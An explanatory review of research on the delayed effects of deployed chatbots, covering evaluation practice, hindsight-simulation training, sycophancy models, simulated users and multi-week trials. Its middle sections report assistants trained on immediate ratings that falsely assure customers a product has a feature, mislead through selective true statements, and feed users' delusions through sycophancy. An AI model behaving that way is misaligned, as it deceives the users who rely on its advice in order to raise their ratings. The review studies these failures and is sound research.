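# Measuring the long-term and delayed effects of deployed language models

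## What short evaluations measure and which costs appear later

Companies that build chatbots judge their language models mainly by having a person or another program score single answers or conversations. These scores cannot capture harms that have not happened yet. A student who relies on a chatbot for every essay may write worse a year later. A traveller may like an itinerary in March and find out in July that one of its connections was impossible to make. To measure these harms, researchers have to go back to people, or to their work, after the conversation has ended.

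Research on the long-term effects of language models is young and borrows most of its methods from psychology, medicine and economics. Its main tool is the longitudinal study, which measures the same people at several points in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found little longitudinal research on sustained chatbot use, though early examples are emerging.

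### How developers train and check a model

Developers train a chatbot in stages, which OpenAI described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after withdrawing an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model. They start with a base model that can only continue text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score called the reward signal, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In practice, the reward signal is a weighted mix of measures of whether the answer is correct, is safe, follows the company's written rules for the model, and pleases users. Changing the weight given to each measure changes the model's behaviour.

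Developers have no automatic test for whether an answer was useful or kind, as they do for a sum or a piece of code, so they usually ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They use many such choices to train a preference model, which then scores new answers in the raters' place. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can also be used in training. Both the comparisons and the clicks are immediate ratings, meaning judgements that people give at once. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often give them before they have acted on the answer, verified its claims or experienced its consequences. These ratings can still be useful, because they are partly forecasts of how good the answer will prove, and a careful rater who knows the subject can forecast well. But training pushes the language model towards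 whatever raises the rating, including answers that only look better.

OpenAI described four of the checks that the new model goes through before release. Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of prompts and score the replies, so they usually cover one answer or a few exchanges. For example, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots behave in small talk, covers replies to opening messages and conversations of at most five turns. The earlier replies in those conversations come from ChatGPT, not the model under test, so the benchmark cannot measure how a model's own replies affect what follows. In spot checks, experts inside the company talk to the model at length and watch for anything that feels wrong. They may notice a bad tone within an afternoon, but they will not see how it affects someone who hears it daily for three months.

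Safety evaluations test for disallowed or dangerous replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on conversations that the company chose because its existing models handled them badly, so the scores do not estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use. Some of these conversations concern self-harm or violence, and typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI also tested the model together with a safeguard that combines warning signs across conversations. These tests have expanded from single messages to whole conversations and a little beyond, but they still score the model's behaviour and do not measure how the user fared afterwards.

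The last check is a small A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of the live product on a share of its users. It is the only one of the four checks that involves ordinary users using the product for their own purposes. OpenAI compares thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but did not say how long the tests run. Such a test could in principle run for months, but it would still mainly record what people do inside the product.

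Outside evaluators invited by a developer also have little time. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for makers of the most advanced models, calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators often get less. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had eight days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. In Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get days instead of weeks. More time would help them find dangerous capabilities, but it would do little to reveal delayed effects because evaluators would spend it testing the model rather than following its users.

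Short evaluations can miss problems that are present from the first day. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed similar. A test set aimed at those errors would have found them immediately. A user's loss of skill, by contrast, does not appear in any of the model's answers. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimising models for users' well-being, puts regret, entrenched beliefs and gradual over-reliance in the same group. Early ratings can also mislead because people may score a tool higher when it is new. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) recommends longer studies, such as one lasting a week, partly for this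 reason.

### What "later" can mean

Some effects appear later because the user changes over repeated use. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Ten mentions in a single conversation may reflect curiosity or exploration of the topic, while one mention in each of ten weekly conversations may point to a higher-risk pattern. The amount of text is about the same in both cases, and only the elapsed time differs. A reviewer who reads the weekly conversations one at a time sees only a passing remark in each. Ten mentions in one evening could also be an emergency, but a reviewer needs the dates to distinguish the two patterns.

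An assistant's replies can look harmless when judged one at a time. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule. But over many sessions the assistant may keep confirming the same account until the user finds other explanations harder to consider. Repetition can also strengthen learning or give useful support, so Li and colleagues do not assume that repeated use is harmful and want evidence about where a given pattern leads.

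The other meaning concerns how an answer turns out once somebody has acted on it. A single conversation is enough, and the user need not have changed. Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension to study such cases. In their example, a student asks ChatGPT for affordable places to travel and rates the conversation straight away. When a booking confirmation reaches her email, the extension asks whether the conversation influenced her decision and whether she would now rate it differently. This is a form of delayed grading, which means judging an answer or piece of work again after its consequences are known. In a two-week run with eight people, the extension captured 182 conversations and obtained second ratings for 71 of them; most changes in trust were decreases. Eight people are too few to show how common such changes are, and a confirmation email does not prove that the chatbot's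 advice led to the booking.

The two meanings call for different data. To detect a change in users, researchers need measurements of the same people before and after they use the model, and a comparison group who used it differently or not at all. To grade an answer once its consequences are known, they need a record of the answer, the decision it informed and the result. Both effects can occur in the same case, as when a series of good advice leads someone to stop checking and the next piece of advice is wrong.

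A change in the model itself is different from both but can be mistaken for either. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year of its launch, all under the same name, and warns in the newer system card that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than those first released. If a survey finds users less satisfied in June than in March, an update in May may be the reason. Two randomly assigned groups who use the same product over the same months both receive the update, so comparing them is safer than comparing users before and after. An assistant can also start to treat a user differently without a new version. Li and colleagues distinguish adaptation to the current conversation, retrieval of stored information about the user, and changes to the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets), of which only the last makes it a different model.

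### Four classes of risk

Mitchell and colleagues sort the effects of long use into four classes. The table gives one instance of each.

| Class | Instance | Why a single conversation does not show it |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective (feelings and relationships) | Emotional reliance on a chatbot that gets in the way of human relationships | Social habits shift only under sustained use |
| Cognitive (thinking and skill) | Loss of a skill after handing the task to a model | The skill fades through lack of practice |
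| Epistemic (beliefs and values) | Persuasion that a chatbot spreads thinly over many conversations | Each push is too slight for a detector that reads one session |
| Clinical (mental health) | Compulsive use that the person finds hard to control | The rate and degree of use rise over time |

The classes overlap. Mitchell and colleagues classify the reinforcement of delusions as an epistemic risk and the worsening of mental illness as a clinical one, though the same person may experience both in the same few weeks. They also note that older technologies carried similar risks, such as the loss of spatial skills from using satellite navigation. They think chatbots increase these risks because they personalise, remember and seem human. The classification helps researchers decide what to measure but does not include rates of harm.

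### Retention, reliance and emotional dependence

Researchers often cannot observe harm directly, so they record a proxy such as retention, the share of users who come back within a day, week or month. A high retention rate can mean that people find the model useful, as they would a good dictionary, or that they use it compulsively, as they might a slot machine. A low rate is also ambiguous, since someone who only wanted help with one letter of complaint has no reason to come back.

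Reliance means using a model's help or advice in place of one's own effort or other people's, much as people use calculators instead of doing arithmetic themselves. Bengio and colleagues note that people may delegate work to AI because it is convenient and practical, and that making them do without it could take away some of the benefit. Reliance becomes a problem when the advice is wrong and nobody checks it, or when a person needs a skill they no longer have.

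Emotional dependence is distress at losing access to a model, or a feeling of needing it, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. These feelings don't establish whether using the model leaves someone better or worse off, since people also miss their friends. Li and colleagues mention studies of AI companions that found people felt momentarily less lonely after use. To call dependence harmful, a study needs further evidence, such as the person seeing less of other people or being unable to cope when the service is down.

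### How to read effect sizes

Questionnaires use different scales, so a difference of "two points" means little by itself. Effect sizes put results into common units. The usual one for comparing two groups is Cohen's d, the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around the average:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

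Suppose that after a month, people who used a chatbot average 42 on a loneliness scale, people who did not use it average 40, and the standard deviation in each group is 10. The effect size is then d = (42 − 40) ÷ 10 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means the average chatbot user is lonelier than about 58% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

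A small effect size (d) can still matter. If a score of 60 marks severe loneliness, about 23 in 1,000 people in the group without the chatbot would reach it. If everyone in the chatbot group moves up by two points, about 36 in 1,000 would, an increase of more than half. The average can also hide larger changes among some users. If a fifth of users rise by ten points and the rest don't change, the average still rises by two.

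The estimate is more precise when more people take part. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) around a d of 0.2 runs from about −0.08 to 0.48, so the data are compatible with no effect. With 1,000 in each group, it runs from about 0.11 to 0.29.

Many studies compare people who use a chatbot to varying degrees, rather than two separate groups. They report a standardised coefficient, often written β, which is the number of standard deviations by which the outcome differs when the predictor is one standard deviation higher, holding the other measured factors constant. If the standard deviation of daily use is 20 minutes and that of loneliness is 10 points, a β of 0.1 means that people who use the chatbot for 20 more minutes a day score one point higher on loneliness on average. β is not interchangeable with d, because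 for two groups of equal size, a d of 0.2 corresponds to a β of only about 0.1. β also doesn't show whether chatbot use makes people lonelier or lonely people use chatbots more.

### Causal control and natural use

A randomised trial, which assigns people to conditions by chance, can separate these explanations, but it is less realistic. Mitchell and colleagues compare the methods and note that trial participants drop out, know that researchers are logging their conversations and typically take part for only a few weeks. Field studies, which use diaries or chat logs, show how large numbers of people use chatbots for their own purposes, but they cannot establish causes, and companies hold most of the logs. Simulated users let researchers explore dangerous conversations without exposing anyone, but the simulations become less realistic over long stretches and cannot reveal risks absent from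 the training data. Withdrawal experiments, which take a model away from people who use it, are closer to trials, and most surveys and incident reports are closer to field studies.

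## Formal models and simulated users

Following users for months is slow and may expose them to harm, so some researchers start with mathematics or simulation. A formal model can show whether a harm would follow from stated assumptions. A simulated user, usually a language model playing a person, can produce weeks' worth of conversation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used both to argue that training on immediate ratings can make an assistant worse for users even when they rate it highly.

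### Why immediate ratings can reward raised expectations

An immediate rating is partly a forecast, and the assistant's words influence it. A user who has just been advised which television to buy can only rate the outcome she expects. Training on such ratings can therefore teach the assistant to raise users' expectations, which may be easier than finding them a better television. Users who act on those expectations then make worse decisions.

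In the formal version, the conversation ends at time k and the user acts for N further steps. Her utility, meaning how well things turn out for her, is

U(τ; θᴴ) = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜᴴ; θᴴ), where t runs from k to k + N

Here τ is the course of events over those steps, sₜ is the state of the world at time t, and aₜᴴ is what the human (H) does at that time. The function r gives the reward that a person with preferences θᴴ gets from each step. The assistant does not know these preferences in advance. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

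The user's state of mind at the end of the conversation, zₖᴴ, includes whatever the assistant has led her to believe. EU(sₖ, zₖᴴ; θᴴ) is the utility she gets on average if the world is in state sₖ and she acts in that state of mind. Liang and colleagues define two ways of valuing the conversation:

Foresight value: V→(zₖᴴ; θᴴ) = E[EU(sₖ, zₖᴴ; θᴴ)], with sₖ ~ bₖᴴ(· | zₖᴴ)

Hindsight value: V←(zₖᴴ; θᴴ) = E[EU(sₖ, zₖᴴ; θᴴ)], with sₖ ~ Pᵂ(· | zₖᵂ)

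E stands for an average, and ~ means "drawn at random from". The formulas differ only in where the state of the world comes from. The foresight value takes it from the user's beliefs, bₖᴴ, so the assistant can raise the value by changing what she believes. The hindsight value takes it from Pᵂ, the predictions that a separate program (the world model) makes about what happens next. The world model's internal state, zₖᵂ, need not include the conversation. The user's beliefs still determine what she buys, but they no longer affect how good the purchase turns out to be.

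Liang and colleagues also prove that seeing further ahead brings an evaluator closer to the ideal judgement. If she sees N steps of two outcomes, o and ō, the probability that she prefers o lies in the range

σ(β(R(o) − R(ō) ± ε)), where ε = γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

R is the total reward of an outcome, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a probability, and β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better outcome. The error term ε covers everything that happens after she stops looking. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, ε is about 3.1 if she stops after ten steps and 0.05 if she stops after fifty, out of a largest possible total of 10. The theorem bounds only the error from the evaluator's limited foresight, not the error from a simulator that predicts the wrong events.

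### A worked example

In one of the paper's test cases, a customer wants the cheapest television that plays 3D films. Option A costs $1,807 and option B $1,475, and both play 3D. Option C costs $953, but its 3D capability is not listed in the assistant's product data. An assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that all three played 3D, and the customer chose C. An assistant trained with hindsight said that C's 3D capability was not specified and recommended B.

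Liang and colleagues score a customer who buys nothing at 0 and one who buys an unsuitable product at −1. A customer who buys a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Suppose product C has an even chance of playing 3D and the customer believes whatever the assistant says.

| | Assistant admits it does not know | Assistant says C plays 3D |
|---|---|---|
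| Customer buys | B | C |
| Score the customer expects when rating at once | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Actual score if C plays 3D | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Actual score if C does not | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Average actual score | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The false assurance gets a higher immediate rating than the honest answer, but a lower one after the purchase. The immediate advantage depends on the customer trusting the assurance. A customer less than about 91% sure that C plays 3D would expect a score below 0.82 from buying it, and would rate the honest assistant higher.

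### Hindsight simulation and its results

*RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, describes a training method that delays the rating until the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, if anything. A world model then generates an outcome, such as whether the product meets the customer's requirement, and the evaluator uses it to judge the conversation. With partial hindsight, the evaluator gets limited information, much as a real buyer learns about the product she bought. With oracle hindsight, the evaluator gets full information, including facts about the products the customer turned down.

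Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer, the evaluator and the world. For each task they collected 11,000 comparisons and tested the assistants on 1,200 new scenarios. They used two common training methods, PPO and DPO. PPO uses a preference model, while DPO adjusts the assistant directly from the comparisons. The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction and true utility both on a scale from −1 to 1.

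| Method | Evaluator's information | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight from a weaker world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Since −1 is the only negative score, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable. Yet their satisfaction was close to the maximum. A company that measured only satisfaction would think the hindsight-trained assistant was much worse. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility for restaurant and course advice.

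The human study randomly assigned 200 people to a Llama-3-8B assistant trained in one of the two ways. Each person had a shopping requirement, asked the assistant questions (its replies were written in advance), decided whether to buy a product and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

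| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differ. The differences in the second rating and in true utility both have a Cohen's d of about 0.8, a large effect. But participants typically finished in under five minutes and were shopping to meet a requirement the researchers had given them. The study shows how people change their ratings when somebody tells them the result, but gives little evidence about how they would feel after living with a purchase for a year.

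In a later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the same team, Liang, Hu and colleagues, controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. When it had no information about the feature the customer wanted, the assistant claimed that the product had that feature in 20.9% of cases before training on user satisfaction and 84.5% afterwards. When it knew the feature was missing, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's internal probabilities suggested that it had not become much more confused about the facts, but that its statements no longer reflected them. Training also made paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, more damaging. Paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the customer's utility before training and 0.89 afterwards.

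An easier method is to ask raters to think ahead. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), participants judged GPT-4o and GPT-5 about equal when asked which advice was best overall, but preferred GPT-4o when asked about long-term benefit, so the wording of the question matters. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) likewise has raters rank advice twice, by what the person would want now and by what would help in the longer term. Both rankings are still forecasts, so a persuasive answer can influence the long-term ranking as well as the immediate one.

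### If the simulated outcome is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate world model can still be useful. If the conversation is not part of the world model's input, the assistant cannot improve the simulated outcome by talking persuasively. Their results partly support this. When they replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the assistant's own much smaller model, true utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

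A simulator with a consistent bias can still reward bad advice. In the television example, suppose the world model gives C a 95% chance of playing 3D when the real chance is 50%. Buying C then scores 0.90 on average in the simulation and buying B scores 0.66, so training favours the assistant that gives the false assurance. C scores higher than B whenever the simulated chance is above about 85%.

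Language models seem to favour good outcomes. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulated people's daily lives and found that the model tended to choose actions that turned out well, even when told to consider setbacks, so long projects finished unrealistically fast. The researchers reduced the bias by generating several paths, from good to bad, and picking one at random. This stops the simulation from always choosing success, but it does not make the success rate match real life.

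Accurate outcomes can also mislead if the evaluator reports only which of two outcomes was better. In the television example, the assistant that gives the false assurance produces the better result half the time, so the two assistants tie even though its average score is far lower. The shopping experiments are also an easy case, because a product either has a feature or lacks it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more adaptive simulation.

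### If the user never recognises the harm

Hindsight helps only if it reveals the harm. *RLHS* describes a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A ($950) and option B ($770) both had them, but the assistant trained with partial hindsight told her that only A did, so she bought A and paid $180 more than she needed to. Because her dishwasher met the requirement, partial hindsight gave her no reason to complain. Oracle hindsight would have exposed the mistake, but it depends on somebody knowing which facts to reveal.

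False beliefs are harder to expose, because the person who holds them thinks they are true. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a formal model of such a user. She starts out undecided about a true claim, such as that vaccines are safe. Each round, she voices an opinion for or against it, with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and tells her about one.

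With probability π, the chatbot replies sycophantically, reporting whatever evidence best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to make that evidence up. Otherwise it picks one piece of evidence at random and reports it truthfully. The user treats every report as impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' rule. Each report raises or lowers the odds she gives the falsehood by a factor of 1.5, so a surplus of twelve misleading reports is enough to make her more than 99% sure of it.

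Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π, the proportion of sycophantic replies, and counted how many users reached that point. Hardly any did with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher when just one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached half when all of them were. A chatbot that could report only true evidence misled fewer users, but it still misled some by choosing which truths to mention. Warning users about sycophancy also lowered the rate, but it stayed above the baseline for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5. At higher values, users noticed the sycophancy and discounted it.

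In this model the chatbot is the user's only source of information, whereas a real person may also ask a doctor or a friend, and the parameter values are arbitrary. The model therefore shows that careful reasoning does not fully protect users, but not how many people are affected. It also shows why a second rating may not help. A user who has become certain of a falsehood will still approve of the conversations that convinced her, unless she has learned the truth elsewhere.

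The formula in *RLHS* has a related gap, since it treats the user's preferences, θᴴ, as fixed. If a year with a chatbot changes what someone wants, she may be content with a life she would once have tried to avoid. The formula gives no way to choose between her earlier and later preferences.

### Language models that play users

The user in Chandra and colleagues' model consists of a few equations. Testing actual chatbots requires a user who can write, so researchers often have a language model play the user. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses 16 cases of twelve turns each, in which a user's delusion escalates. Another model scores whether the chatbot confirmed the delusion, helped with something harmful or suggested getting help. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) gives each simulated user a vulnerability and an aim. One of them has depression,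 feels very alone and gradually tries to make the chatbot her main emotional support. For *AI Psychosis* (2026), researchers built simulated users from real people's Reddit posts and tracked delusion-related language from turn to turn.

These tests can catch a chatbot that gives in under pressure, but they cover very little time. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) stops each conversation after at most six turns. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) is a rare longer example, following 20 simulated students for 50 days. When the chatbot's prompt made it incite the students, their average dependence on AI rose from 0.12 to 0.63, and 14 of the 20 stopped attending class. The program stores each student's dependence as a number, so the result partly reflects the rules the designers chose for changing that number. It can suggest a hypothesis for a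 study of real students.

Researchers have done little to check whether simulated users behave like people in distress. *DelusionEval* (2026) reviews earlier simulated tests of delusion and finds that none is based on real conversations between users and chatbots. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two co-authors with doctoral training in clinical psychology rated simulated users' messages for distress and delusional content, but saw each message without the surrounding conversation. Their ratings can confirm that a message sounds distressed, but not that distress grows over a conversation as it does in a patient.

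### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users drift because the number of directions a person's life could take grows with time, as Mitchell and colleagues explain, and because models struggle to keep a personality stable while letting circumstances change. Gong and colleagues also saw the opposite problem, in which simulated people kept returning to the same routines even though each step looked plausible. Giving the model the full history and telling it to be varied did not solve this. Their system keeps a separate record of each person's goals, plans and knowledge, and it repeated itself less in a 60-day run. They measured whether the simulated lives were coherent but did not compare them with real ones.

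Simulated users are also more easily pleased than real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with 1,000 real conversations on the same tasks. Simulated users gave much more positive feedback and volunteered more about themselves. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 when it played a person tailored to the task. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people take over the customer's role in 165 customer-service tasks. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, one group of people scored 92.7 against another, and the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0. Simulators also rated the service more leniently than people did, with GPT-5.1's ratings higher by 18% of the scale.

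Training a simulator on real users' messages may help, but the evidence conflicts. UserLM, a simulator trained this way, came closest to real users overall in Liu and colleagues' comparison, though that comparison drew partly on the chat collection used to train UserLM. On Zhou and colleagues' index, UserLM scored only 62.0, below many ordinary chatbots.

In customer service tests, an agreeable simulated customer makes the assistant look better, so the direction of the error is fairly clear. The direction is less clear for long-term harm, because an agreeable simulated user might follow a chatbot into a delusion more readily than a person would, or might give up the delusion as soon as the chatbot objects. Researchers therefore cannot correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount.

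Stereotyping arises because a short description, such as a person's age and occupation, leaves most of that person unspecified. The model fills in the rest from its training data, including the prejudices in that data. A simulator can also represent some groups worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well. Swapping one simulator for another changed the assistant's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

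A simulator can combine problems from its training data in new ways, but it has little basis for predicting a reaction that nobody has yet written about. For example, the scenarios used to test for delusion in *The Psychogenic Machine* mirror cases that had already been reported among real users.

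## Randomised trials that follow users for weeks

A trial with real people avoids the biases of simulated users, but it can establish the effects only of what the researchers randomly assign. If they assign the kind of chatbot but let people choose how long to use it, a link between hours of use and loneliness is only a correlation.

### Assigned chatbots and chosen hours

The distinction matters most for a widely reported trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person one of three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, non-personal or open-ended), making nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured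 loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the assigned conditions, although both the users and the chatbot behaved differently across the groups. Each mode had about 327 users, so the 95% confidence interval for a simple comparison of two modes extends about 0.15 either side of the estimated Cohen's d. Adjusting for users' starting scores narrows it. A large effect of voice is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a small one.

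The team's first version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025), was more favourable to voice. According to its abstract, voice chatbots at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. According to the discussion, participants were less lonely on average after the study, but everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it cannot show whether their loneliness would have fallen anyway. The October 2025 revision drops the claim about voice from its abstract.

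Both versions report that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration*, the researchers designed the trial to find out how types of use and features such as voice affect people. They set a daily minimum but did not otherwise assign how much people used the chatbot. In *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a critique of the first version, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues argue that lonely people may simply have talked to the chatbot for longer.

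Fang and colleagues had adjusted for each person's score at the start. Ophir and colleagues think this is not enough and recommend analysing the change in each person's score instead. Whether that helps depends on what else is in the equation:

final score = a + b × starting score + c × use

final score − starting score = a + (b − 1) × starting score + c × use

Subtracting the starting score from both sides of the first line gives the second, so c, the estimated effect of use, is the same in both. Leaving out the starting score would create a different bias, because people who begin with extreme scores tend to move towards the average whatever they do.

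Events during the month are a more serious problem. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, and adjusting for a score from the first day cannot account for that. Ophir and colleagues also recommend randomly assigning people different amounts of use, which would settle whether heavier use causes the loneliness. They add that participants averaged only 5.32 minutes a day and that even the most engaged averaged under 28. Use in this trial was heavy only relative to other participants, so we can learn little from the results about people who talk to a chatbot for hours each night.

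### How a steering vector sets a dose

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) kept the schedule of conversations the same for everyone and varied how hard the chatbot tried to befriend the user. The team, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, calls this behaviour relationship-seeking. It includes humour, simulated emotion, claims to have had personal experiences, and signs of personal interest in the user.

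They controlled it with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model towards a particular behaviour. In this case the model was Llama-3.1-70B and the layer was number 31:

steered activations = A₃₁(q) + λv

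A₃₁(q) is the activations that the text q produces at that layer, v is the steering vector, and λ is the dose. To find v, Kirk and colleagues used about 15,900 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. An algorithm adjusted v until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

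A written instruction to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can override it. The researchers simulated users who asked the chatbot midway through a conversation to behave more like a close friend or more like a tool. Models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a separate test, 297 people perceived steadily more relationship-seeking as the steering dose increased, and the replies stayed coherent.

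Higher doses of the vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. People who received a friendlier chatbot therefore also received a more sycophantic one, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two traits.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues tested whether liking and wanting also separate in people who use chatbots. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, representative of the population by age, gender and race, to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person's dose, whether the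 person discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was. Every Friday they answered questions about attachment. For the main one, on separation distress, they rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. The table compares people given a positive dose with people given a negative one. Differences are in points on a 0–100 scale, except for the two health measures, which are in standard deviations.

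| Measure | Average difference | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | Stable |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster at higher doses |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster at higher doses |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured before and after |
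| Emotional health | 0.00 (not significant) | Measured before and after |
| Social health | +0.04 (not significant) | Measured before and after |

The gap narrowed from 11 points to 4 because ratings of the relationship-seeking models dropped by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people growing to like models they had at first rated lower. A developer who trained on first-session ratings would overstate the lasting appeal of friendliness by a factor of nearly three.

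Separation distress, by contrast, rose by 1.92 points a week across all groups. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. As a check on the questionnaires, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and invited them to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time for no extra pay. About 44% did, and their group's odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of 1,506 other people who had talked to the chatbot only once. But the average rate did not differ significantly between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model.

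Kirk and colleagues also looked at whether liking and wanting separated in individuals. In 23% of participants, distress rose while enjoyment fell. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and for every 11 if the conversations are also about personal matters. They call the pattern a signal of dependency formation, but it is far from a diagnosis because it depends only on the direction of two fitted trends, however slight.

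Kirk and colleagues used the five doses to plot a dose-response curve, a standard tool of pharmacology that shows how the size of an effect changes with the dose. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at 0.5 and were lower at 1. A trial that compared only the ordinary model with the friendliest one would have underestimated the effect of moderate friendliness. Products on the market were already close to the peak. When the researchers had another model grade single replies from 100 chatbots, the median chatbot released in 2025 matched a dose of 0.28.

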